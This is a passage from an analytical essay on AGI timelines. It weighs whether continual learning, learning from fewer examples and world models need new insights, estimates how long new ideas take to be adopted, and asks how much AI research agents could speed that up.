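SSI may be working on something related. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) carried an unconfirmed report that the company's model updates its parameters as it reads. In July, Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) noted that SSI had given no public demonstration in two years, although Sutskever said it had research worth scaling up.

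### Learning from fewer examples

By age thirteen, a child has typically heard or read fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because children also learn by seeing and touching, and the model knows about far more subjects. Sutskever accepts that teenagers know much less than a model but thinks they understand what they know much more deeply.

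One explanation is that much of the learning happened during evolution. Sutskever finds this plausible for sight and movement. LeCun has pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever replies that they start with excellent vision, and that at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive. The explanation works less well for mathematics and programming, which are too recent to have shaped human evolution. Since people learn these quickly too, he infers that the brain uses some better general principle of learning.

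The inference is reasonable but uncertain, since mathematics may reuse older abilities such as spatial reasoning. Sutskever himself says neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case matching human learning could take more computing power as well as a new principle. He also says he has opinions about the principle but can't discuss them. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a critical forum post, objects that he gives no evidence and no specific engineering principle.

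Patel argues that models are hard to teach, a separate problem from the amount of data they need. A senior researcher can train a junior one by talking and showing them code, without designing exercises with checkable answers. Sutskever thinks people can learn this way because they have a robust sense of how well they are doing. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a value function, which estimates during a task how well the task is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model that takes a thousand steps on an approach that won't work learns nothing from them until it has submitted a final answer.

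Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he says developers could get the same results without them, only more slowly. If so, value functions would be an increment. He thinks the deeper problem is that models are much worse than people at applying what they learn to new situations.

Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues used familiar methods to address the data problem in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They asked how to get the most from a fixed amount of text when computing power is plentiful. Training repeatedly on the same text soon makes a model memorise it, so they used about thirty times the usual weight decay. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With 200 million tokens, the combination did as well as their baseline method would have with about five times as much data.

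A fivefold gain is large for such ordinary changes. But closing a gap of more than 100,000-fold would take about seven gains of that size, and only if their effects multiplied fully. Earlier experiments suggest that combined improvements often yield less than the product of their separate gains.

### Predicting the physical world

A world model predicts what will happen next, ideally for each action the system might take. A robot with a good one could compare possible actions before moving. Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models. He has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world. He also thinks predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details nobody can predict, such as the movement of leaves.

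He prefers to have a network predict a summary of the scene, as in Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025. Meta first trained the network on more than a million hours of video, showing it parts of each video and having it predict numerical summaries of the hidden parts. Meta then used fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach a second network how actions change the scene.

To plan, the robot gets a picture of the desired result. If *z* is the summary of the current scene, *g* is the summary of the picture, and *P* is the prediction network, the computer looks for the actions *a* that minimise

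distance = |*P*(*z*, *a*) − *g*|

where the bars mean adding up the absolute differences. If one action leads to a predicted summary of (2, 5), another leads to (3, 2), and the goal is (3, 1), the distances are 5 and 1, so the computer prefers the second action. The robot makes the move and plans again.

Meta tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data. It picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of trials and a box in 65 per cent, compared with 15 and 10 per cent for Octo, a system that imitates recorded robot movements. These results are good for so little robot data. But planning took about 16 seconds per action, and the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps because the system could plan a grasp but not a long task.

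### Do leading researchers expect to need new ideas?

LeCun is the firmest critic of existing methods. In September 2026, Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Sutskever is less hostile to existing methods, but he thinks research matters most again after an "age of scaling" from about 2020 to 2025. He doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and complains that the field has more companies than ideas.

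This is a change of emphasis for Sutskever. Patel had interviewed him earlier, when Sutskever was still at OpenAI, and titled one part of that interview "New ideas are overrated".

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that scaling alone might be enough to reach AGI. But he suspected that AGI would also need one or two breakthroughs as important as the Transformer or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

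Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, expects a long list of improvements. He told Patel in October 2025 that models lacked continual learning and had several other weaknesses, but that these problems were solvable. He thought in ten years developers would probably still be training giant neural networks by gradually adjusting their parameters. His evidence included rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern training methods cut its errors by more than half, and further progress took more data and computing power. He concluded that training methods, data and computing power all have to improve together.

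Patel's position is close to Karpathy's. In a December 2025 essay, Patel predicted that continual learning would arrive gradually. He compared it with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 demonstrated that ability in 2020, and developers have been improving it since.

Other researchers think present methods may be enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and long contexts could provide much of the same benefit. He regarded longer contexts as an engineering problem. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Anthropic, had gone further in May 2025, saying that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work if developers collected enough of the right data.

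All of these people have a stake in the answer. Amodei's company sells language models, while LeCun and Sutskever have raised money to build alternatives. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, investors put $23 billion into 29 new research laboratories within two years, although fewer than 35 per cent of them had released a commercial product. The funding shows that investors take the need for new ideas seriously, but it isn't independent evidence that they are right.

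A survey of less prominent researchers found more agreement. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence included it in a March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies.

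The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the result as a verdict on language models, but the question covered every current approach. Respondents also weren't asked whether AGI needs a conceptual insight. Someone who expects AGI to come from fifty small improvements, for example, might answer "unlikely" if they see those improvements as more than scaling up, or "likely" if they count them as part of the current approach, so Karpathy's view is compatible with either answer.

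The survey is also old for this subject, because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and many answers must have come before researchers had much experience with reasoning models. Respondents also seem to have answered only some of the chapters. Most of the percentages AAAI gives for its ethics questions are consistent with 160 respondents but not with 475, so the 76 per cent may come from fewer people than the headlines suggest.

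### How would the missing ideas score?

The scoring guide was made for published techniques, but most of the techniques that would supply these abilities don't exist yet. We can only score the kinds of solution that people have in mind, and the table gives two for each ability. It leaves out size of gain because anything that supplied the missing ability would score 2 on it by assumption.

| Possible solution | Novelty | Generality | Missing inputs | Redesign | Likely label |
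|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continual learning:** longer context, memory files and frequent retraining | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | Increment |
| **Continual learning:** a new rule for changing parameters during use | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | Unknown | 1 or 2 | Insight |
| **Fewer examples:** stronger weight decay, averaged models and better data | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Increment |
| **Fewer examples:** a new principle that makes learning carry over better | 2 | 2 | Unknown | 1 or 2 | Insight |
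| **World models:** more video and robot data for existing designs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Increment |
| **World models:** planning with predicted summaries of scenes | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 | Insight |

Scorers will disagree most about continual learning. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant for a year. The assistant could save notes on every project, search them when needed, and keep the most useful ones in its context. Each month, the developer could add successful work to the training data and release an updated model. None of these steps is new, but together they would give the assistant more information about the company by the end of the year.

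A supporter of the first row would say that this is learning on the job and that the remaining work is engineering. Patel's saxophone example is the best reply. Notes store facts well, but not skills that are hard to put into words. Monthly retraining could store such skills, but the developer would need enough examples to train on, whereas a person corrects a mistake after a few attempts. If this reply is right, continual learning depends on learning from fewer examples, and the two abilities may need the same idea.

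Even a working method can be hard to classify as an engineering increment or a conceptual insight. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues kept training a model on the text it was reading, so that it stored the text in some of its parameters. In models with 3 billion parameters, this method used long texts as well as ordinary attention did and was 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens, but it was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text.

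One scorer could call that method a replacement for attention, which would make it an increment. Another could say that a model that learns while it reads has a different purpose from one that stops learning at release. The two would choose different labels while agreeing about every experimental result. The method doesn't carry lessons from one text to the next, which supports the first scorer's view for now.

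People disagree less about world models. The scene summaries and the search over actions both have precedents, so a novelty score of 1 seems fair. But someone who thinks language models already contain a usable world model would expect to need only more video, not a redesign. Robot data is a missing input on either view, because the internet contains far less of it than text.

Chain-of-thought prompting qualified as an insight because it changed which problems people thought a model could solve. By that standard, even a clever way of organising memory files would be an insight if it suddenly let models learn a job, but if twenty modest improvements together did the same, perhaps none of them would qualify. The label then depends on whether progress comes in one step or many, which nobody can know in advance.

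People can also easily mistake a weak version of an idea for a strong one. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess through self-play, which means competing with copies of itself, but this lacks much of what play does for a child. Likewise, a paper can demonstrate continual learning on a few passages of text while leaving most of the problem open. Forecasters will be too optimistic if they count an ability as achieved when the first such paper appears, but they will overlook a lot of progress if they wait for a perfect version.

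### Has "this needs a new idea" been a good prediction?

In a 2022 interview, LeCun described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move with the table. He thought no text explained this, and that a model trained on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000". GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, correctly answered the question of what would happen to the object.

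OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4's design, but it described a Transformer trained to predict the next token and then adjusted using human feedback. As far as outsiders can tell, the improvement came from more computing power and data. GPT-4 also accepts images, so it is an imperfect test of what a model can learn from text alone. LeCun's wider claim, that good planning needs a different kind of world model, could still be true. But he chose this example to show what such models couldn't do, and they could do it little more than a year later.

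The ARC-AGI tests provide a longer record, starting in 2019, when François Chollet, then at Google, published the first. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge, so memorising text from the internet shouldn't help much. In June 2024, when Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a prize for solving the test, they said progress towards AGI had stalled and new ideas were needed. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent on the test.

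In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on Chollet's ARC-AGI test with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Chollet said that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these results. He had been right that the test needed something new, but the new method was built on a language model and arrived about six months after the ARC Prize launched.

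Later versions of the test were meant to be harder for such models. ARC-AGI-2 has more complicated grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the rules by trial and error.

| Test | Early result | Later result | What is known to have changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LeCun's table** | Predicted failure, 2022 | GPT-4 correct, 2023 | Mostly more computing power and data | Increment, probably |
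| **ARC-AGI-1** | GPT-4o, about 5%, 2024 | o3, up to 87.5%, December 2024; GPT-6 Astra, 98.5%, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, then further training | Insight, then increments |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | o3, about 3%, 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77%, February 2026 | More reasoning and training, as far as outsiders know | Increment, probably |
| **ARC-AGI-3** | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5%, March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 | Undisclosed training; better software around the model | Partly unknown |

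OpenAI reported the 98.5 per cent in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The lower score used the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games, which allows a fair comparison between companies. The higher score used software with OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context, which raised the same model's score by 37 percentage points without changing its parameters.

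This is good evidence for the view that better context management can substitute for much of continual learning, at least over the length of a game. It doesn't explain the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months. OpenAI may have found an important new training method or trained on many similar games. It hasn't published a description of what it changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the change was an insight.

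Judging by the record, the claim that something needs a new idea seems a poor basis for expecting a long wait. In the one case where a new idea clearly helped, it came quickly. But the cases aren't a fair sample of everything that critics have called missing. Failed predictions make good stories, so people remember them more than predictions that keep being right. Catastrophic forgetting has troubled researchers for 37 years and belongs in the record as much as LeCun's table does.

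### What passing a test leaves open

Chollet designed his puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. A high score shows efficient learning only if the system had little preparation for the puzzles. OpenAI had trained the early version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it makes the score harder to interpret, because practice can substitute for efficient learning.

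Sutskever thinks this happens widely. He suspects developers choose reinforcement learning exercises by taking inspiration from the tests on which they want a new model to do well. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agrees that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever says models are like the first student, only more so.

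His account would explain why models that do very well on hard tests have made odd mistakes in ordinary work. He described asking a model to fix a bug. It introduced a second bug, and when told about that one, it brought back the first. Newer models may do this less, but the point about preparation doesn't depend on this example.

In the AAAI survey, 75 per cent of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research.

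A stricter test would control what the model had already learned. Researchers could remove every mention of angular momentum from the training text but keep the rest of physics and mathematics. They could then teach the trained model the concept from a few examples and ask it to solve unfamiliar problems. Success would be strong evidence that it could learn a new concept, since it couldn't be repeating old answers. The experiment would be expensive because it requires training a capable model from scratch, and removing every indirect reference would be difficult.

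A model can also fail a test of an ability it has. Better software brought out an ability in GPT-6 Astra that someone who saw only its lower score on ARC-AGI-3 might have thought it lacked. Chain-of-thought prompting similarly brought out models' ability to do arithmetic in 2022.

The most relevant test of continual learning would be a long period of real work. Patel remarked that a new researcher at SSI probably becomes a net benefit within about six months. An evaluator could have a model work at a real job for six months, keeping notes and receiving parameter updates, then compare it with a fresh copy on new tasks from the same workplace. A third copy could have the notes but not the updates. If it did as well as the first, notes would be enough for that job. If it did much worse, the first model would have learned something from the updates that it couldn't get from its notes.

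## What lag should be projected for ideas AGI may still need?

The time until developers use a missing idea is the wait for someone to think of it plus the lag from publication to first use. The dated cases give some basis for estimating the lag, but little for estimating the wait. In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to estimate the wait by counting past insights and guessing how many are left.

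### Counting the insights

The Median Group's model assumes that AGI will arrive once researchers have accumulated enough insights, meaning fundamental advances in understanding that let machines do more without using more resources, so buying more chips doesn't count as progress. The group listed the major technical insights in the history of AI and who discovered each one. According to the forum post *More Insight Timelines*, the list covers all the insights that the AI of 2018 required and goes back to China's Han dynasty, about two thousand years ago. The earliest entry is probably a method for solving simultaneous equations.

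Epoch AI explains in a review of AI forecasts how the list becomes a date. The group took the discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. The slope of the line is the pace, *r* insights a year. The user then guesses *s*, the share of the necessary insights that people have already found. If people have found *n* insights, AGI needs *n*/*s* in total, and

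years left = *n*(1 − *s*) / (*s* × *r*)

Suppose the count starts in 1945 and the insights have arrived evenly over the 81 years since. Then *r* is *n*/81, *n* cancels out, and 81(1 − *s*)/*s* years remain.

| Guess at the share already found | Years left | Date of the last insight |
|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 4 | 2030 |
| **90%** | 9 | 2035 |
| **75%** | 27 | 2053 |
| **50%** | 81 | 2107 |
| **10%** | 729 | 2755 |

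The projected date depends almost entirely on this guess. Raising it from 75 to 90 per cent brings the date forward by eighteen years, even with no new evidence about the pace of research.

Users who don't want to choose a single share can use a Pareto distribution, which gives some probability to very large totals. In a simple version, the chance that AGI needs more than *x* insights is (*n*/*x*)^α, where a smaller α makes huge totals more likely. At a steady pace, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is then

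(*a*/(*a* + *t*))^α

where *a* is the number of years since 1945. If α is 1, this is Lindy's law again.

Epoch AI gives the model's probability of AGI as 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000. The simple version gives similar results if α is 0.25 and the calculation starts in 2022, with 7 per cent by 2050, 16 per cent by 2100 and a median in the 3170s. But an α of 0.25 also implies a 56 per cent chance that people have found less than a tenth of the necessary insights. The dates follow from that assumption, so anyone who finds it implausible has reason to reject them too. Epoch AI's staff gave the model only 3 per cent of the total weight when they weighted five forecasting models.

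### Can anyone count insights or guess the share?

Splitting every insight into two smaller ones would double both the number found and the pace, leaving the projected date for AGI unchanged. Uneven splitting does change the date. The Transformer, for example, can count as one insight or several, and if people describe recent ideas in more detail than old ones, the pace looks faster and AGI seems closer. A list from 2018 could also undercount recent ideas and make AGI seem further away, because nobody yet knew which of them would turn out to be important.

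The estimate also depends on the starting date. If a quarter of the insights on the list came before 1945, a guess of 50 per cent puts AGI 108 years away instead of 81. Adding more ancient mathematics to the list would push the estimate later still, unless the user also raised the guess.

The share is much harder to defend, because knowing it requires knowing the total, and that requires knowing how to build AGI. The share can also change without any discovery. When GPT-4 correctly answered LeCun's question about the object on the table, an insight he had thought necessary turned out not to be needed for that problem. The model can't represent this, because it doesn't allow extra computing power to replace an insight.

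Epoch AI also questions whether insights will keep arriving at a constant pace. The pace may fall if researchers have found the easy insights first, or it may rise as investment grows. There is no reason to expect these two effects to cancel out exactly.

Even if the counting worked, the model would give only the date of the last insight. It has no separate term for the time between publication and use.

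### One missing idea

A two-term projection combines a wait and a lag. Applying Lindy's law to the nine years since the Transformer gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important idea within three years, a 50 per cent chance within nine and a 75 per cent chance within 27. Among the dated techniques that had no missing input, the median lag was one year and the longest was about five years (59 months).

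With the middle estimate of the wait, the total is 10 years with a short lag and 14 with a long one. The longer lag adds four years to the forecast, while increasing the wait from three years to 27 adds 24. On these numbers, how slowly insights spread matters much less than when somebody will have the idea.

However, the record since 2017 can't contain a lag longer than nine years. Someone who distrusts that record could instead use the 18-year average lag that Wissner-Gross found for older breakthroughs. The middle forecast would then be 27 years, two-thirds of it from the lag.

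### Three missing ideas

If AGI needs three ideas, the projected lag depends on whether researchers can look for them at the same time. Suppose each idea has the same chance of being found in any year, and the average wait for one idea is nine years.

If researchers look for all three ideas in parallel, the first discovery takes an average of 9/3 = 3 years. The second takes another 9/2 = 4.5 years on average, and the last takes 9 more, for a total of 16.5 years. If each idea has the same lag, only the last one's lag adds to this total, because developers will already be using the others.

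If the three ideas must come in sequence, nobody can find one until the previous one is in use. The forecast therefore has to include all three lags, which add up to 27 years.

| Missing ideas | Average wait (years) | Total with one-year lags | Total with five-year lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| **Three, in parallel** | 16.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| **Three, in sequence** | 27 | 30 | 42 |

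Long lags add only four years to the forecast if AGI needs one idea or three in parallel, but twelve years if it needs three in sequence. Slow adoption would therefore delay AGI by decades only if the lags were much longer than in the recent cases, or if AGI needed a long chain of ideas that depend on one another.

Researchers have discovered some ideas in parallel but applied them in sequence. Christiano and colleagues described learning from human preferences in the same month that the Transformer paper appeared. But InstructGPT first needed a capable Transformer, and o1 needed a base model that could already solve some problems.

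The next few ideas might follow either pattern. Learning on the job and learning from few examples may need the same idea, which would make the list shorter than it looks. But researchers may not be able to tell what a continually learning system lacks until someone has built one and used it for a year.

### What else would the idea need?

So far the projection has used a short lag and a long one, with no explanation of which to choose. Classifying an idea as an insight or an increment doesn't help, because among the dated techniques the median lag was 21 months for clear insights and 20 for clear increments. A list of the inputs an idea still lacks is more informative. The projected lag is then the time until the last input arrives plus the lag after readiness.

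The table below uses 41 months for software, which is how long mixture-of-experts waited for GShard, and 46 months for chips, which is how long 8-bit training waited for the H100. In the other rows, the lag after readiness is 12 months, the median for techniques that already had everything they needed.

| What the idea still needs | Wait for inputs (months) | Lag after readiness (months) | Total lag (months) |
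|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| **Three six-month trials, one after another** | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| **New software** | 41 | 7 | 48 |
| **A new chip** | 46 | 13 | 59 |
| **New software, then a new chip** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Each of the five rows could describe either an insight or an increment. With a nine-year wait for the idea itself, the total ranges from 10 years to a little over 17.

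A new rule for changing a model's parameters during use shows how to make such a list. Companies can now serve many customers from one copy of a model because everyone uses the same parameters. If the model learned separately from each customer, a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would need a separate 140 GB copy for each one. If learning changed only 1 per cent of the parameters, the company could store about 1.4 GB of changes per customer, plus a record of which parameters had changed. The version with full copies might need new hardware before anyone could afford to sell it widely, while the version that stores only changes might need only new software. Both would also need long trials, because a week of testing can't show whether a model will retain what it learned for six months.

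Nobody can list the missing inputs for an idea that nobody has described. The best substitute is how often past techniques lacked an input. Nine of the fourteen dated techniques lacked nothing, and the median lag for the other five was 48 months. If an idea AGI still needs is like these fourteen, its average lag should be about two years, counting one year for each of the nine and four for each of the five ((9 × 1 + 5 × 4)/14). But all fourteen techniques succeeded, and researchers designed most of them for systems that already existed. An idea that replaces those systems will probably lack more inputs, so two years is best treated as a low estimate.

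### Could a new approach mature within two years?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that language models will never become AGI and that a new kind of AI, closer to the human brain, will replace them. Once that approach has shown obvious promise, he thinks it will need only zero to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He estimates that this stage will last at most two years, enough time for fifteen people to do 30 person-years of work. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which puts the same stage at millions of person-years.

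Byrnes argues from the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks much the same throughout, and the instructions for the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome. Yet this one design let people invent farming, science and computers without modification. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't found.

He then explains why progress should be sudden. A language model gets most of its ability from imitating human text, so it becomes useful early but has trouble going far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. By the time it could do useful intellectual work, it would have overcome nearly all the obstacles. Developers could then make it larger and faster or run many copies.

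Byrnes also discusses an objection in the style of the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On this view, developers could use size, speed and copying to make up for a system's other faults before it reached human level, so progress would be gradual. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the system become impressive but kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

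That reply is weaker than the rest of the argument, because developers often discover bottlenecks only when they reach them. Moonshot found the problem with Muon's attention scores during a medium-sized trial, and MiniMax found weaknesses in linear attention only in larger models. AlphaZero is also a favourable comparison because it could play itself as fast as its chips allowed, whereas a system that is learning to run a company has to wait for customers to respond.

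Byrnes's two years start when the approach becomes clearly relevant to AGI, so they don't measure the full adoption lag, and he says that getting to that point takes most of the work. If someone published the core idea in 2010, it stayed obscure until 2035, and it led to superintelligence in 2037, that would fit his account of the final stage, but the lag would be 27 years. His argument is a reason to expect little warning, and it is compatible with Brooks's view that ideas spend decades in the laboratory first. Byrnes guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

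### The chips are already there

A more ordinary argument for a short lag is that developers already own the computers. The machine used for the Transformer paper would have needed about 1,500 years at full speed to do the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs used to train DeepSeek-R1. Five thousand H100 chips, the number Inflection used in 2023, could do it in just over three weeks at 40 per cent of maximum speed. Developers could therefore take a new method that needed as much computation as R1 from a small experiment to a full-sized model without waiting for a new data centre.

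In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. His estimate rests on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and nobody has a working system that could confirm it. But if he is even roughly right, thousands of small groups could test ideas for such a system, and large laboratories would have no special advantage.

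### Why it could take longer

Developers may need large tests to recognise the right idea, because some gains grow with scale and hardly show in small models. Suppose a laboratory has 50 equally promising ideas and can run one large test a month. On average, it will reach the right idea after about 25 months. If small tests could reliably eliminate 40 of the wrong ideas, the average would fall to between five and six months. The delay comes from choosing among candidates, so it would be just as long if the right idea were a trivial change.

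A new method may also run slowly on chips and software designed for Transformers. These chips are fast when they can use each parameter many times after fetching it from memory. A method that changes all the parameters of a 30-billion-parameter model after every token would have to read 60 GB and write 60 GB each time, at two bytes per parameter. That takes an A100 chip about 0.06 seconds, so learning from a million tokens would take about 17 hours. If the method could instead change the parameters once per thousand tokens, the memory traffic would take only about a minute and the arithmetic about ten minutes. So a method that learns from each experience separately could be about a hundred times slower on this chip, even if it does no more arithmetic. Developers might reject it for that reason, although a different chip could make it practical.

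The third reason is that an idea still needs improvement after its first use. GPT used the Transformer in 2018, but models that could solve Olympiad problems took another seven years of improvements. If the idea missing from AGI also needs seven more years, the forecast for a single idea rises from 10–14 years to 17–21. This fits Hanson's view that a big insight needs many smaller ones to make it work.

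Seven years is probably too many to add. Developers spent much of that time building data centres, collecting text and learning to train large models, and they could reuse at least some of that work. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models went through a long series of improvements largely because they depend on huge amounts of data and computing power, and that a brain-like system wouldn't. He also expects developers to borrow refinements from the vast literature on the brain. But neuroscientists still disagree about what the cortex computes, so it is unclear how easily anyone could turn that literature into working code.

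### Would AI agents speed up insights as much as increments?

All these estimates assume that people will do the research at about the same speed as before, but AI agents (language models that can run programs and work through long tasks) now do part of it. They are probably most useful where a computer can check the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such cases. In one, agents searched for faster ways to train a GPT-2-sized model and reportedly beat the best human result. Muon came from the same kind of contest, so agents may already be able to find some increments like Muon.

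Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents do research without a fixed score to improve. They took the main research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how a model trained on tables of data could detect that new data differed from its training data. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics chips to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results on a six-point scale.

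The first paper scored 2 and the second 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they gave up good ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no method of that kind would work.

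The agents also received useful criticism and couldn't act on it. They could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and left more than half their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had much the same result, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

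Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, that the graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They also didn't test incremental questions, so the experiment doesn't directly compare the two kinds of advance. Neither question was about anything as important as the Transformer. Still, an agent that can't recover when its first hypothesis fails seems unlikely to find a new foundation for AI.

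Anthropic has reported a much larger contribution from agents inside the company, saying that Claude now writes 80 per cent of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But the share of code a model writes doesn't show how much faster research gets done or whether any of it produced an insight.

Outsiders have had trouble checking claims like this. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence, most of which comes from voluntary and patchy company disclosures, isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation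 of AI research.

A large share of automated work can also produce a small gain in speed. The Next Web reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing more of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If agents make a fraction *p* of a project *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times as fast. For example, if writing code took up a quarter of a project's time and agents did it instantly, the project would finish only 1.33 times as fast.

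The same formula applies to the wait and the lag. Suppose that engineering is 80 per cent of a five-year lag but only 30 per cent of a nine-year wait, and that agents make engineering ten times as fast. The lag falls to 1.4 years, but the wait only to about 6.6. The total drops from 14 years to 8, and most of what remains is the wait for the idea. These percentages are guesses, but the result will be similar whenever engineering is a larger part of adopting ideas than of finding them.

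Once insights exist, agents could therefore shorten the time it takes to adopt them almost as much as they could for increments. A developer has to reproduce a published technique before adopting it, and agents have become good at this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which a model must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Success rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. If agents could also rebuild methods from their descriptions, they could search old papers for neglected ideas and try them on modern chips, which might shorten some long lags.

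Agents would help less with steps that take a fixed amount of time. They might help to design a chip, but a factory still has to make it, and a six-month trial of a system that learns on the job still takes six months. They could also propose more ideas for large tests than a laboratory can run. Some of the time saved on engineering would then go into choosing which ideas to test, which requires the kind of judgement that the agents lacked in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues.
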